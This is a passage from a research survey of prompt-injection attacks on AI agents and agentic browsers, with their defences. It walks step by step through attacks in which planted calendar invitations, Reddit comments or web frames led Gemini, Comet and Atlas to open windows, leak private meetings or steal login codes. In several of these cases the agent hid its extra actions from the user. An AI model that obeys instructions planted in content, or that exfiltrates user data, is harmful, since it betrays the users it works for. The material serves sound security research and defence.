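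The more relevant change was Agentic Mode, introduced on 16 July 2026. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, explain that when a compatible AI agent takes control of the browser, the extension hides its interface and gives the agent only the logins that the user has approved for the current task. This works without any setup, which partly answers Zenity's objection about defaults. However, the agent must be compatible, and although Cohen and Culea say that agents other than Claude are supported, they don't name Comet.

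Companies can now choose among presets for how long their employees' vaults stay unlocked. Under the "Strict" preset, 1Password locks whenever it isn't in use. This shortens the time in which an agent could find the vault open, but employees have to unlock it with a fingerprint or password each time they use it.

### The cost of asking too often

Frequent confirmation prompts annoy users and can also weaken security. Zenity Labs warns that Perplexity's decision to have the agent ask more often could lead to "decision fatigue", more commonly called approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts begin to approve them without reading. The researchers argue this without measurements, so they can't say how many prompts a day it takes before users stop reading.

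The argument is still plausible, and it implies that a prompt's content and timing matter as well as its existence. If someone asks Comet to accept a meeting and then sees a prompt for permission to fill in their 1Password password, the request is strange enough to make them stop, unless the same prompt has already appeared twenty times that day for harmless reasons. A prompt that requested only permission to continue would give them much less information.

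### Filling in a password that the model never sees

Requiring confirmation before a password is released doesn't stop the agent from leaking it afterwards. 1Password's alternative lets the agent use a login without reading it. The company introduced the idea on 8 October 2025, a few weeks before Zenity reported the attack on Comet. Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, explains that people were pasting passwords into their instructions so that agents wouldn't get stuck at login pages. This put the passwords into the model's context and scattered them across prompts and logs.

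1Password first built the system, called Secure Agentic Autofill, for Browserbase, a company that runs browser agents on remote machines. In July 2026 it released a version for Claude. 1Password's security notes for the Claude version describe the process in detail:

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for a login to that site. It can add a short reason.
2. The 1Password app on the user's computer shows a prompt with the matching logins. The user can approve the suggestion, choose another login or refuse.
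3. If the user approves, the app sends the login to the browser extension over an encrypted channel. The extension keeps it encrypted in memory.
4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login, provided that the page matches a website saved with it, and submits the form.
5. If the login works, Claude resumes on the next page, where the password is no longer visible. If it fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude can look at them again.

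Claude receives the title of the approved item, the username and websites saved with it, and whether the attempt succeeded. The password and any one-time code stay out of the model's context, so an injected instruction to repeat the password would fail, however persuasive it was.

1Password treats Claude's stated reason for requesting a login as untrusted and displays it as plain text, so that an injection can't use it to imitate 1Password's interface. The user still has to decide whether the request makes sense. An agent that has followed an injection may give a plausible but false reason, so the name of the requested login is a safer guide.

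The extension discards an approved login when the agent reports that its task is done or when the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest. That limit is slightly longer than the eight hours in Zenity's test, but the agent can now use only the logins that the user approved for one session, whereas Comet could open the whole vault.

The design also relies on the company that makes the agent. 1Password verifies that the Claude desktop app is genuine when the user first connects it, then trusts it to identify its own sessions accurately. The pause in step 4 presumably depends on Anthropic's software, because that software controls when Claude reads the page. 1Password lists a compromised partner app among the risks it accepts, but says such an app would still need the user's approval for every login.

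1Password's developer documentation says that in the Browserbase version, Browserbase may be able to tell that a matching login exists even when the user refuses the request, though it can't see a list of the user's items.

1Password's instructions restrict the Claude version to Macs. It can't use passkeys, which let people sign in without a password, and it may fail on sites where people sign in through Google or another service. On 22 October 2026, 1Password announced a broader product for personal AI agents. Hall (2026) reports in *1Password launches solution for safely using logins with AI agents* that the product started with Meta's Muse and Grok Bot and had a waiting list.

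### What stays exposed after the login

1Password's protection largely ends once the agent has signed in. According to 1Password's security notes, the agent product's own safeguards then govern what the agent does on the website. The agent can read the account's pages and use its buttons, and an attacker can still try to direct it through an injection.

Cohen and Culea give the example of a shop owner who asks Claude for a summary of revenue from Stripe, a payment service. The owner approves the login, and Claude never sees the password. But if a customer had hidden an injection in text that appears on the Stripe dashboard, Claude would read it while signed in to the shop's account. The attacker could then try to get customer records or issue a refund without needing the password.

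Credential filling would not have protected Ana either, because she had signed in to her email before her agent started. It also doesn't protect a user who has signed an agent in to the web vault, where every password is page content that the agent can reveal and read, as Comet did.

Keeping the password from the model still limits the damage. An attacker who gets a password can use it later from another computer and try it on other sites where the victim may have reused it. Without the password, the attacker has to act through the agent during the session, though some of the harm can last, for example if the agent adds the attacker's address to the account as a recovery contact.

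More approvals could cover some of this, but they would bring back approval fatigue. Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* reports that 1Password lets Claude work through multi-step tasks across several signed-in sites without requesting credentials at each one. This makes the product tolerable to use, but it also means the user's last decision may come at the login page, before the agent has read the content behind it.

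## Calendar invitations against Google's Gemini assistant

A calendar invitation can also carry a prompt injection into an assistant that isn't a browser. Google's Gemini assistant is a chatbot that can connect to a user's Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and smart-home devices. Its model uses these services by calling tools, which are functions that the surrounding code provides, rather than by clicking through web pages. One tool lists the week's events, for example, and another creates an event.

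In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair used calendar invitations to make Gemini open a flat's windows and leak the titles of the user's meetings, among other things. In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed an attack in which Gemini copied details of private meetings into a new calendar event that an attacker could read.

### What the attacker needed

Nassi and colleagues attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant in early 2025, using their own accounts. They assumed an attacker who knows the target's email address, has no expertise in attacking machine learning, and sends the target an invitation, an email or a shared document. In most of the demonstrations, they put the injection in the title of an invitation, whereas Zenity Labs later hid its text for Comet in the description. The titles were several sentences long, so a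 user who looked at the calendar directly might have noticed something odd.

The invitation also has to get into the calendar. Google lets users add invitations from everyone, only from senders they know, or only after they have responded to the invitation by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, and add that Google discourages the known-senders option by warning that senders may learn they aren't in the user's contacts. Some plausible attackers, such as a spouse or a boss, would be known senders anyway.

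The attacker then waits for the user to ask the assistant about upcoming events. The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to act, but only by doing something people do several times a day.

### Actions that wait for a "thank you"

Google had built the assistant with some protection against one service being used to attack another. A main model, the orchestrator, handles the conversation with the user and assigns tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, smart home and other services. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's working context stays private. But each agent's output has to go to the orchestrator, and the calendar agent's output includes event titles.

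The attack on the windows went as follows:

1. The user asks Gemini about upcoming meetings.
2. The calendar agent returns the event titles, including the injection, which imitates the end of the calendar data and the start of new instructions.
3. The injection tells the assistant to do nothing until the user types an everyday word such as "thanks".
4. Gemini lists the meetings as usual.
5. The user thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator starts the Google Home agent, which opens the windows.

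The delay puts the harmful action in a later turn, which begins with a message from the user and involves no new outside content. Nassi and colleagues recommend that the assistant start no more than one agent in a single run of the model, but this limit alone wouldn't stop the attack, since the calendar agent runs in one turn and the Home agent in the next. They also propose that once a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant should need the user's confirmation before it starts other agents or apps. This rule suits the delayed attack better, but the code enforcing it would have to keep a record of the outside data across turns.

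The researchers used the same method to turn on the boiler and the lights. On Android phones, the assistant can also open other apps, which let the researchers use those apps' permissions. They had it open a Zoom link, which streamed video of the user into their meeting. They also had it load a web page, which started a file download and revealed the phone's IP address and thus its rough location.

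The researchers stole meeting titles by sending two invitations. One had instructions for the assistant to build a web address with the names of the day's events in it, and the other had instructions to open that address when the user said thanks. Opening it sent six meeting titles to a server that logged the request. An injection in an email's subject line leaked another email's subject in the same way. Both thefts depended on loading an outside address, as did the attack on Comet.

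### The risk scores

Nassi and colleagues adapted their risk assessment from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated 14 outcomes, then estimated how the ratings would change if an assistant had several defences. They count all 14 as demonstrated in their abstract, but describe demonstrations of only 11 in the text.

| Outcome | Demonstrated in the study | Risk | Estimate with defences |
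|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the user through Zoom | Yes | Critical | Medium |
| Windows opened | Yes | Critical | Medium |
| Theft of emails | Yes | Critical | Medium |
| Worm that spreads by email | No | Critical | Medium |
| Theft of meeting details | Yes | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | No | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive replies | Yes | High | Low |
| Boiler turned on | Yes | High | Low |
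| Lights turned on | Yes | High | Low |
| User's rough location | Yes | High | Low |
| Spam | Yes | Medium | Very low |
| Events deleted or added | Yes | Medium | Very low |
| File downloaded | Yes | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation stored in long-term memory | No | Low | Very low |

The researchers relied on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger for the disinformation attack. They inferred from the spam attack that phishing was possible, since an assistant that recommends one link can recommend another. They also inferred from the theft of emails that a worm was possible.

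Ten of the 14 risks (71%) are rated high or above, although Nassi and colleagues give the figure as 73%. Excluding the three outcomes they didn't demonstrate leaves eight of 11, so the share barely changes.

Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four scores, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. The open windows count as critical because someone could photograph the user at home. The researchers scored the chance of a burglary one step lower.

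Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. An attack by invitation needs an ordinary laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no particular timing (3), the target's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request from the user (2). The average is 2.5, and any average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely".

None of the six scores measures how often the injection works, and the researchers report no success rate. "Very likely" therefore means that the attack is easy to attempt. That ease still counters the view they set out to refute, that attacking such a system takes expensive hardware and a machine learning specialist.

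The estimates in the last column are less secure. Nassi and colleagues reached them by reasoning, without building the defences or attacking them. They assumed that an attacker facing all the defences would need a cluster of GPUs (the chips used to run and train AI models), advanced expertise, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. These assumptions bring the average score down to about 1.17, just under the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If any one of the scores were a point higher, the six medium risks would return to high.

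### Google's response to the study

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a blog post from June that thanks the three researchers, describes five protections around the model:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other content,
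- reminders in the prompt to follow the user's task and ignore instructions in the content,
- code that refuses to load external images and removes suspicious links,
- confirmation prompts for certain actions, and
- notices telling users when Google has blocked something.

Nassi and colleagues say that these protections either didn't work or weren't yet in place when they ran their attacks. Google says, in a statement supplied for the paper, that it introduced or improved several of them in response. It says Gemini now requires explicit approval for risky operations that involve Workspace data (such as Gmail, Calendar and Drive), cross between applications or control devices. Google also reran the researchers' injections with many variations and was satisfied that the defences held.

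In its statement, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with videos of a working product opening windows. Google also credits the researchers with helping it to "shut down a novel prompt injection attack". This acknowledgement and Google's changes to the product are good evidence that the attacks were real. The only evidence for the fixes is Google's internal tests, for which the statement gives no numbers.

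### Private meetings copied into a new event

Miggo disclosed its attack seven months after Google's blog post. Android Authority reports that the attack used no malware or suspicious links. The injection was in an invitation's description and did nothing until the user asked an ordinary question about the calendar, such as "Am I free on Saturday?" To answer, Gemini read the relevant entries, including the attacker's.

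Gemini then followed the planted request by summarising the user's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, and creating a new event with the summary in its description. According to CyberInsider, the event was titled "free". Gemini answered the user's question by saying that the time was free, and gave no sign that it had done anything else.

The attacker could read the summary in the calendar. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, told The Hacker News that the attack bypassed Google Calendar's privacy controls. A colleague who can see someone's calendar normally sees a private meeting only as a busy slot. The new event was not private, so anyone allowed to read ordinary events could read what Gemini had copied into it.

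Whether the attacker could see the new event depended on the company's calendar settings. Miggo says the attacker could see it in "many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE (2026) says "some", and neither gives a count. If the event was visible because colleagues shared their calendars, the attacker would most likely be another employee or an outsider who had taken over an employee's account.

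TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* describes a different last step, in which Gemini added the attacker to the new event. This would be more serious, since a guest can read an event regardless of the company's sharing settings. However, in the statements TechRadar quotes, Miggo mentions only the calendar configuration.

### Why blocking addresses would not have helped

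The attack met all three conditions for theft inside Google Calendar. The invitation was the untrusted content, the user's other meetings were the private data, and the new event carried the data out. Gemini didn't need to open a local file, so a block on `file://` addresses like the one Perplexity added to Comet would not have stopped the attack. A ban on outside navigation or a filter for suspicious links would not have stopped it either, because Gemini didn't load a page on the attacker's server.

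Rules based on origins would also have let the attack through. The rule Trail of Bits proposed still allows requests to the one origin an agent has read from, and here the agent would have both read from and written to the calendar. A list of permitted sites, like the one Google uses for its agent in Chrome, has the same limitation if the calendar is on it.

Any place where an assistant can write and an attacker can read can serve the same purpose. The security firm Praetorian drew this conclusion from a separate attack, described by The Hacker News, in which an assistant wrote its hidden system prompt into form fields. Meta's broader version of the third condition covers this case.

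Miggo's injection was also hard to detect. The 2025 injections imitated system markers and assigned the assistant a new role, which are patterns a classifier could recognise. Miggo's text was "plausible as a user request", as the company put it in SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. People ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings and create events. The request was malicious because it came from the sender of an invitation, and a detector can't identify that from the wording alone.

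Checking the action is more likely to stop the attack. Nassi and colleagues had already recommended that an assistant ask for confirmation whenever one agent uses a second tool in the same run. Reading the calendar and then creating an event would trigger this rule, but so would a genuine request to find a free hour and book it. The confirmation prompt would also have to show the event's description, because a user who had just asked about Saturday might well approve a new event called "free" if they could see only the title.

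Code could instead make an event private whenever Gemini creates it after reading private entries. This would have hidden the summary from colleagues without having to ask the user anything, but it wouldn't have helped if Gemini had also added the attacker as a guest.

Users can select "Undo" in the notification that confirms an action, according to Google's help page *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*. That removes an unwanted event, but it is a weak remedy for a leak because an attacker may already have read the event.

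### What Google changed after Miggo's report

SecurityWeek reports that Google confirmed and addressed the vulnerability, but neither it nor The Hacker News says how Google addressed it. Google's confirmation is the main outside support for Miggo's account, since the press coverage repeats Miggo's description and mentions no independent reproduction. Miggo sells security products, so it stood to benefit from the attention. None of the coverage gives a success rate.

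Google later described a defence that could apply to Miggo's attack. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), who works on Google's AI security team, writes that a central policy engine governs confirmations, the cleaning of links and "tool chaining", meaning which tools the assistant may use in sequence. Such a policy could require approval before Gemini creates an event based on what it has just read. Gavish doesn't mention the attack or say which sequences the policies restrict. Google's 2025 post gave only one example of a confirmation, for deleting events.

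These policies are hard boundaries that Google can change quickly through configuration. For urgent cases, Gavish also mentions blocking text that matches a known pattern. This can stop copies of a published injection, but an attacker can find many other ways to word a request to summarise some meetings.

The slower work is to generate variants of each new attack, retrain classifiers on them and revise the instructions for models that act as defences. Google then runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without a given defence, which is a sound way to measure its effect. Gavish says that model training has reduced the success rate of attacks, but he doesn't publish the rate or the size of the reduction. He also writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

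## Web pages that make an agent read other websites

An injection on a web page can affect anyone who opens the page and asks an agent about it, whereas a calendar invitation has to be sent to a particular person. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* how a Comet user could lose an account this way. Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building its own agent.

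They hid an injection in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the post and pressed Comet's button for summarising the page. The agent then did the following:

1. It opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read the email address there.
2. It entered that address on Perplexity's login page, and Perplexity emailed the user a one-time password.
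3. It opened Gmail, where the user was signed in, and read the password.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the password.

With those two items, the attacker could sign in as the user. The user was already signed in to Perplexity, so in step 2 the injection gave the site's address with an extra dot at the end. The browser treats that address as a different host, so the existing session didn't apply.

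Perplexity made an initial fix within two days of the report, but Brave found it incomplete a day later. A test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked. After publishing on 20 August, Chaikin and Sahib found that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack, and they reported it again.

### Why the browser's check never runs

The theft involved three websites, but Comet's same-origin policy did not block it. That policy restricts scripts, and the agent read Gmail and wrote on Reddit as the user would. Between those two steps, the password was text in the model's context without a label showing that it came from Gmail, and no code compared its source with its destination.

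The same thing can happen within a single page. Many pages embed a frame (an iframe) from another site, such as an advertisement. The policy keeps the frame's scripts apart from the surrounding page's, but a screenshot shows the frame and the page in one image.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the same-origin policy in an agentic browser is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

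### Four zones and four violations

Trail of Bits offers a general model of these attacks. It divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state,
- third-party servers, which usually run the model,
- browsing origins, meaning the websites that hold the user's private data, and
- the external network, which includes everything an attacker controls.

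Trail of Bits then names four ways in which data can cross between zones when it shouldn't. The examples come from its own attacks.

| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network to chat context | A planted document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| CTX_IN | Browsing origin to chat context | The agent fetched the user's name from a signed-in site |
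| REV_CTX_IN | Chat context to browsing origin | The agent signed the user in to an account that the attacker controlled |
| CTX_OUT | Chat context to external network | The agent opened an address that contained the user's data |

An injection alone can only mislead the user. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can steal the conversation, and if it can also read signed-in sites, the attacker can steal data from those sites. Brave's attack combined all three, which correspond to Willison's three conditions for theft. The model adds REV_CTX_IN to these. The agent silently signs the user in to the attacker's account, and the user may then type in private information, believing the account is their own.

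Trail of Bits also found that lists of approved sites don't reliably stop stolen data from getting out. In one test, the agent requested a made-up subdomain of Wikipedia whose name was the stolen data. The subdomain didn't exist, but anyone watching unencrypted traffic could read its name when the browser looked it up.

### How the University of Washington tested seven browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, security researchers at the University of Washington, tested by hand which browsers leave these paths open. They used the latest stable version of each browser on a Mac in late January and early February 2026.

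The researchers built pages on two domains with short statements about a fictional Alice. A main page said that she liked cats, and a frame inside it said that she liked horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Similarly, koalas showed that it had read a second tab, and donkeys showed that it had read text hidden in the page's markup. Another statement said that Alice liked either pigs or cows, depending on a cookie. Every agent gave the answer for the user's own cookie, so all of them saw pages as the signed-in user does.

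The researchers also asked the agents to fill in a text box and a password box. Finally, they opened a page with instructions for agents and told each agent to do what the page said. This is a lenient test of injection because the user has told the agent to obey the page.

One success was enough for a "yes". When an agent failed or refused, the researchers repeated the attempt at least three times in fresh chats. A "no" may therefore mean either that the browser's design prevents the action or only that the model declined, in which case a cleverer prompt might work.

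| Browser (tested late January to early February 2026) | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types when the user asks | Follows the test page's instructions | Way around the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Demonstrated |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission | Through Agent Mode |
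| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Conditions present |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Conditions present |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No | Conditions present |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | Not found |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | Not found |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | Not found |

Atlas, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet opened a way around the policy because their agents could both read a frame from another site and type into a page. Copilot read tabs from other sites without asking, but it couldn't type into a page an attacker controlled. Firefox was the most restrictive. Its agent received page content only when the user pressed a "Summarize page" button, which put the outer page's text into a prompt that the user could see.

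These results date quickly. Gemini couldn't type into pages when the researchers began, but it could after Google released Auto Browse in late January. By August, Zenity was demonstrating attacks in which Copilot in Edge opened websites and corrupted a database, so the Edge row is probably outdated too. Google limits which sites Chrome's agent may use for a task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the browser chooses them.

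### What the working attack achieved

The researchers completed the attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page contained a frame from another domain, a simplified injection and a form that submitted itself. When the user asked for a summary, the agent included the frame's text in it and typed the summary into the form. The page then sent the summary to the researchers' server.

The attack also worked in the other direction, with the injection in the embedded frame and the stolen data in the page around it. This version is more worrying because an advertisement on a webmail page, for example, is already next to the user's private data. In the first version, the attacker has to embed a page that contains private data, and most sensitive sites refuse to load inside another site's page or don't receive the user's cookies there.

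The attack showed that this kind of attack was possible in Atlas, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner give no success rate. They had no working injection for the other three browsers and had not tried to develop sophisticated ones. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a full end-to-end injection. Zenity later published attacks on Atlas with injections that worked on realistic requests.

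Two of the agents had other abilities that would make a successful injection more harmful. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could both read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude could also run its own JavaScript on any page, because Anthropic built it as a browser extension with access to every site. In a second demonstration, instructions in an embedded frame led Claude to alter the page containing the frame, though only after the user typed "Yes". On their FAQ page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for this reason.

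Atlas, Gemini and Comet also drew on earlier chats when they answered questions in a new tab, which could let a page mislead them without any injection. Comet, for example, listed animals from several of the Alice pages together. If a user had once asked about a phishing page with a false telephone number for their bank, the agent might later give that number as the real one. The page only has to contain the false number, so a detector that looks for instructions would not catch it.

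Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively, while Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. The paper says Perplexity hadn't replied either, but a University of Washington news release says it declined the report. Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research, which found Edge to be among the safer browsers, but the test pages and prompts are public, so others can check the results.

### Counting violations with SOPBench

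Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed which agents could carry data across sites, but not how often they do it. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark that measures this. It has mock versions of ten kinds of private site, such as a bank, a pharmacy and an inbox. It pairs each one with mock versions of five places where people post or submit text (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), which gives 50 combinations.

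A test with an attack has three steps:

1. The user asks the agent to do something on the private site that involves personal data, which stays in the agent's interaction history.
2. The user moves to the second site and asks for something harmless, such as a reply to a comment.
3. An injection on the second site tells the agent to write the personal data there.

Wang and colleagues define the violation rate as the share of runs in which the agent writes text that exactly matches the data the attacker requested in the injection. Paraphrases and partial leaks don't count, so the rate probably understates how often agents leak data.

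They tested each combination 100 times on three open-source agents, and three times on Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate by hand. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 when running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 when running Gemini 3.1 Pro. These injections, written by hand without any automated search for better wording, succeeded against Comet where Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple test page had failed.

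The rates varied widely with the setting. In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, GPT-5.4 leaked data from a mock HR site to Reddit in 3% of runs, but it leaked data to Google Forms in every run from nine of the ten private sites. This is probably because the user had asked the agent to fill in the form, and the attacker owned the whole form. When Wang and colleagues had another model repeatedly rewrite the injection based on the agent's responses, the rate from the HR site to Reddit rose from 3% to 49%.

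The researchers also tested whether the agent would leak data without an attack. They embedded the private site in a frame on the second site, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and put the summary in a text box. The agent copied private data from the frame in every run, but it never leaked anything when it visited the two sites one after the other with no injection. A user who asks for a summary of the whole page might mean to include the frame, so it is debatable whether all the transfers from the frame were unauthorised.

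### How SOPGuard enforces the policy

Wang and colleagues' proposed defence, SOPGuard, restores the missing comparison. They built it into BrowserOS, where it works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin as a label.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used, and gives the new text the labels of all of them.
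3. Before the agent types text into a page, code compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard holds the action back and shows the user both origins, with buttons to approve or deny.

If an agent writes a summary from a bank page and an email, the summary is labelled {bank, email}. The agent cannot enter the summary into either site without approval, because one of the labels differs from the destination.

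The second step is delicate because the labels depend on the model's judgement. SOPGuard could avoid asking the model by giving every new text the labels of everything the agent had read so far, but then an agent that had visited a bank in the morning would need approval to post a harmless comment in the afternoon. Asking the model reduces these false alarms. The code still always enforces the comparison, but the model may assign the wrong labels.

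The researchers scored each of the model's label sets by dividing the number of origins it shared with the correct set by the total number of distinct origins in the two sets, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with up to ten origins involved, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored somewhat lower. An adaptive attacker can also target this step by trying to make the model attribute the stolen text to the attacker's own page. In 100 test cases, hand-written attempts barely raised the violation rate, and automatically refined ones raised it slightly after many more tries.

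Apart from those adaptive attacks, SOPGuard brought the violation rate in BrowserOS to zero, with and without injections. It had no statistically detectable effect on task success across four sets of tasks. On one, Mind2Web, GPT-5.4 scored 0.324 with SOPGuard and 0.328 without it. Running time rose by 2.07% to 5.79%, or about three seconds on a Mind2Web task that had taken a little over two minutes. The extra model calls also cost money.

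The zero violations exclude any transfer that the user approved, because Wang and colleagues define such transfers as authorised. Their result shows that SOPGuard prompted the user at the right moments, but not whether a tired user would press "Deny". SOPBench also measures only what the agent writes into a page, whereas Zenity's attacks on Comet sent data out in a page's address.

As an alternative, the researchers tried five injection detectors on the second group of sites, and none was reliable. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of pages with injections, depending on the site. WebSentinel missed at most 1% but flagged 6% to 44% of clean pages.

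### Tasks that need data to cross sites

SOPGuard asks the user instead of blocking every transfer because many ordinary tasks need data to move between sites. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send a friend on Discord the delivery details of an online order. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to collect laptop specifications from several retailers and compare them in a note-taking app. Its test environment has 28 linked mock websites and 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which need data to cross from one site to another. Trail of Bits' proposed rule, which bars an agent from making further requests once it has read from two origins, would allow few such tasks.

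Zverev and colleagues also tested SOPGuard against 56 attacks, and between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded, depending on the model. The rate was higher than the earlier zero because these attacks were broader. Some stayed within one site, for instance by having the agent post private account details in a public comment there. Others made the agent do something harmful without moving any data between sites. SOPGuard compares origins, so it has no basis for blocking either kind. It would presumably have missed Miggo's attack on Gemini too, because the private meeting details never left Google Calendar.

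The researchers assumed that the model would obey every injected instruction it read, and replaced its next actions with the attacker's. The percentages therefore measure how much SOPGuard lets through once an attacker controls the agent, and give little indication of how often that happens. However, the simulated user refused every request that the attacker had influenced, and real users would refuse fewer.

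A competing design by Zverev and colleagues, SPIDES, blocked all 56 attacks. It tracks labels for individual parts of a page, so it can treat a shop's own text differently from a customer's review on the same page. The website's operator has to supply those labels. SPIDES also interrupts the user more often, averaging 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

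## Detectors tested on injections found on real websites

Perplexity trained BrowseSafe, one of the detectors that did badly on SOPBench, on web pages with invented injections. In October 2026, researchers at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers presented BrowseSafe++ (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection in which most of the injections come from live websites. They used it to test current models as detectors and to train small detectors of their own.

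### The first version and its invented attacks

Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues built the original benchmark in *BrowseSafe* (2025), wrapping anonymised website text in newly generated HTML to make 14,719 pages. They put injections in some pages, either hidden in the markup or worked into the visible text. They also added harmless look-alikes, such as hidden form fields and HTML comments, to both attacked and clean pages. Average accuracy across more than 20 models was 90.2% on pages without look-alikes and 81.2% on pages with three, so the models were partly reacting to complicated HTML.

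The detector that Zhang and colleagues trained caught 84.1% of the attacked test pages, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained an injection. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two figures, so it is high only if both are. It fell from 0.905 to 0.788 when the researchers tested a version of the detector on injections in parts of the page where its training data had none.

Lasso, a security company that sells guardrails for AI systems, later got 36% of its attacks past BrowseSafe. *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that this took hours and used standard techniques, including encoded text. Lasso had a commercial reason to look for failures, but its result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' own measurements, in which the detector worked best on attacks like those in its training data.

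### Injections captured from production pages

For BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's existing classifier, which also uses a language model, had flagged about 603,000 of them. The researchers added a daily sample of pages that matched any of 25 text patterns, bringing the total to 1,152,315 pages.

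They removed duplicates, masked personal information, and had three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) judge each remaining page twice. They kept a page if it was judged to contain an injection at least four times out of six. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed.

To protect privacy, another model then rewrote each page with fictional names and new prose, leaving only the injection unchanged. Human reviewers inspected about a tenth of the rewritten pages. After further checks, 32,187 production pages remained, and the researchers added 6,488 pages with injections from the first BrowseSafe.

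Each of these 38,675 attacked pages has a clean copy, identical except for the injection. Both copies come as HTML, Markdown (plain text with light formatting), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. Each pair has a task for an agent to attempt on the page.

The clean copies address a common weakness in training data for detectors, which is that attacked and clean pages differ in more than the injection. If most of the attacked pages were forum threads and most of the clean ones were news articles, a detector could score well by flagging forums, but it would fail on an ordinary forum thread or an attacked news article. BrowseSafe++ includes each thread both with and without the injection, so a detector can't use the topic, layout or writing style to tell which copy is attacked. It also can't use harmless instructions on the page, such as "click here to continue", because they appear in both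 copies.

### A small detector trained on the pairs

Chen and colleagues used 29,500 of the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a set of two detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Both are tiny by current standards, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each.

For each pair, training reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

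Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy, and f(x) is the detector's score for a page, where a higher score means an injection is more likely. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty for wrong classifications that grows as the detector becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The first part of the formula trains the detector to judge each page separately, because in use it has no clean copy for comparison.

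The second part compares the two copies. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is well below zero and otherwise grows with z. The penalty is therefore small once the attacked page scores higher than its clean copy by well over the margin m. For the text detector, the researchers set m to 0.5 and the weight λ to 0.75.

For example, if the attacked page scores 2 and the clean copy scores −1, the loss is about 0.28. If the clean copy also scores 2, perhaps because both contain a stern notice to customers, the loss rises to about 1.86. The comparison between the two scores contributes 0.73 of that total, and the detector can reduce that part only by responding to something that differs between the copies.

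The text detector can't process a long page all at once, so it scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and gives the page the highest window score. This lets it catch an injection anywhere on the page. An instruction spread across several windows might escape detection if each window looks harmless, but Chen and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Detection, false alarms and cost

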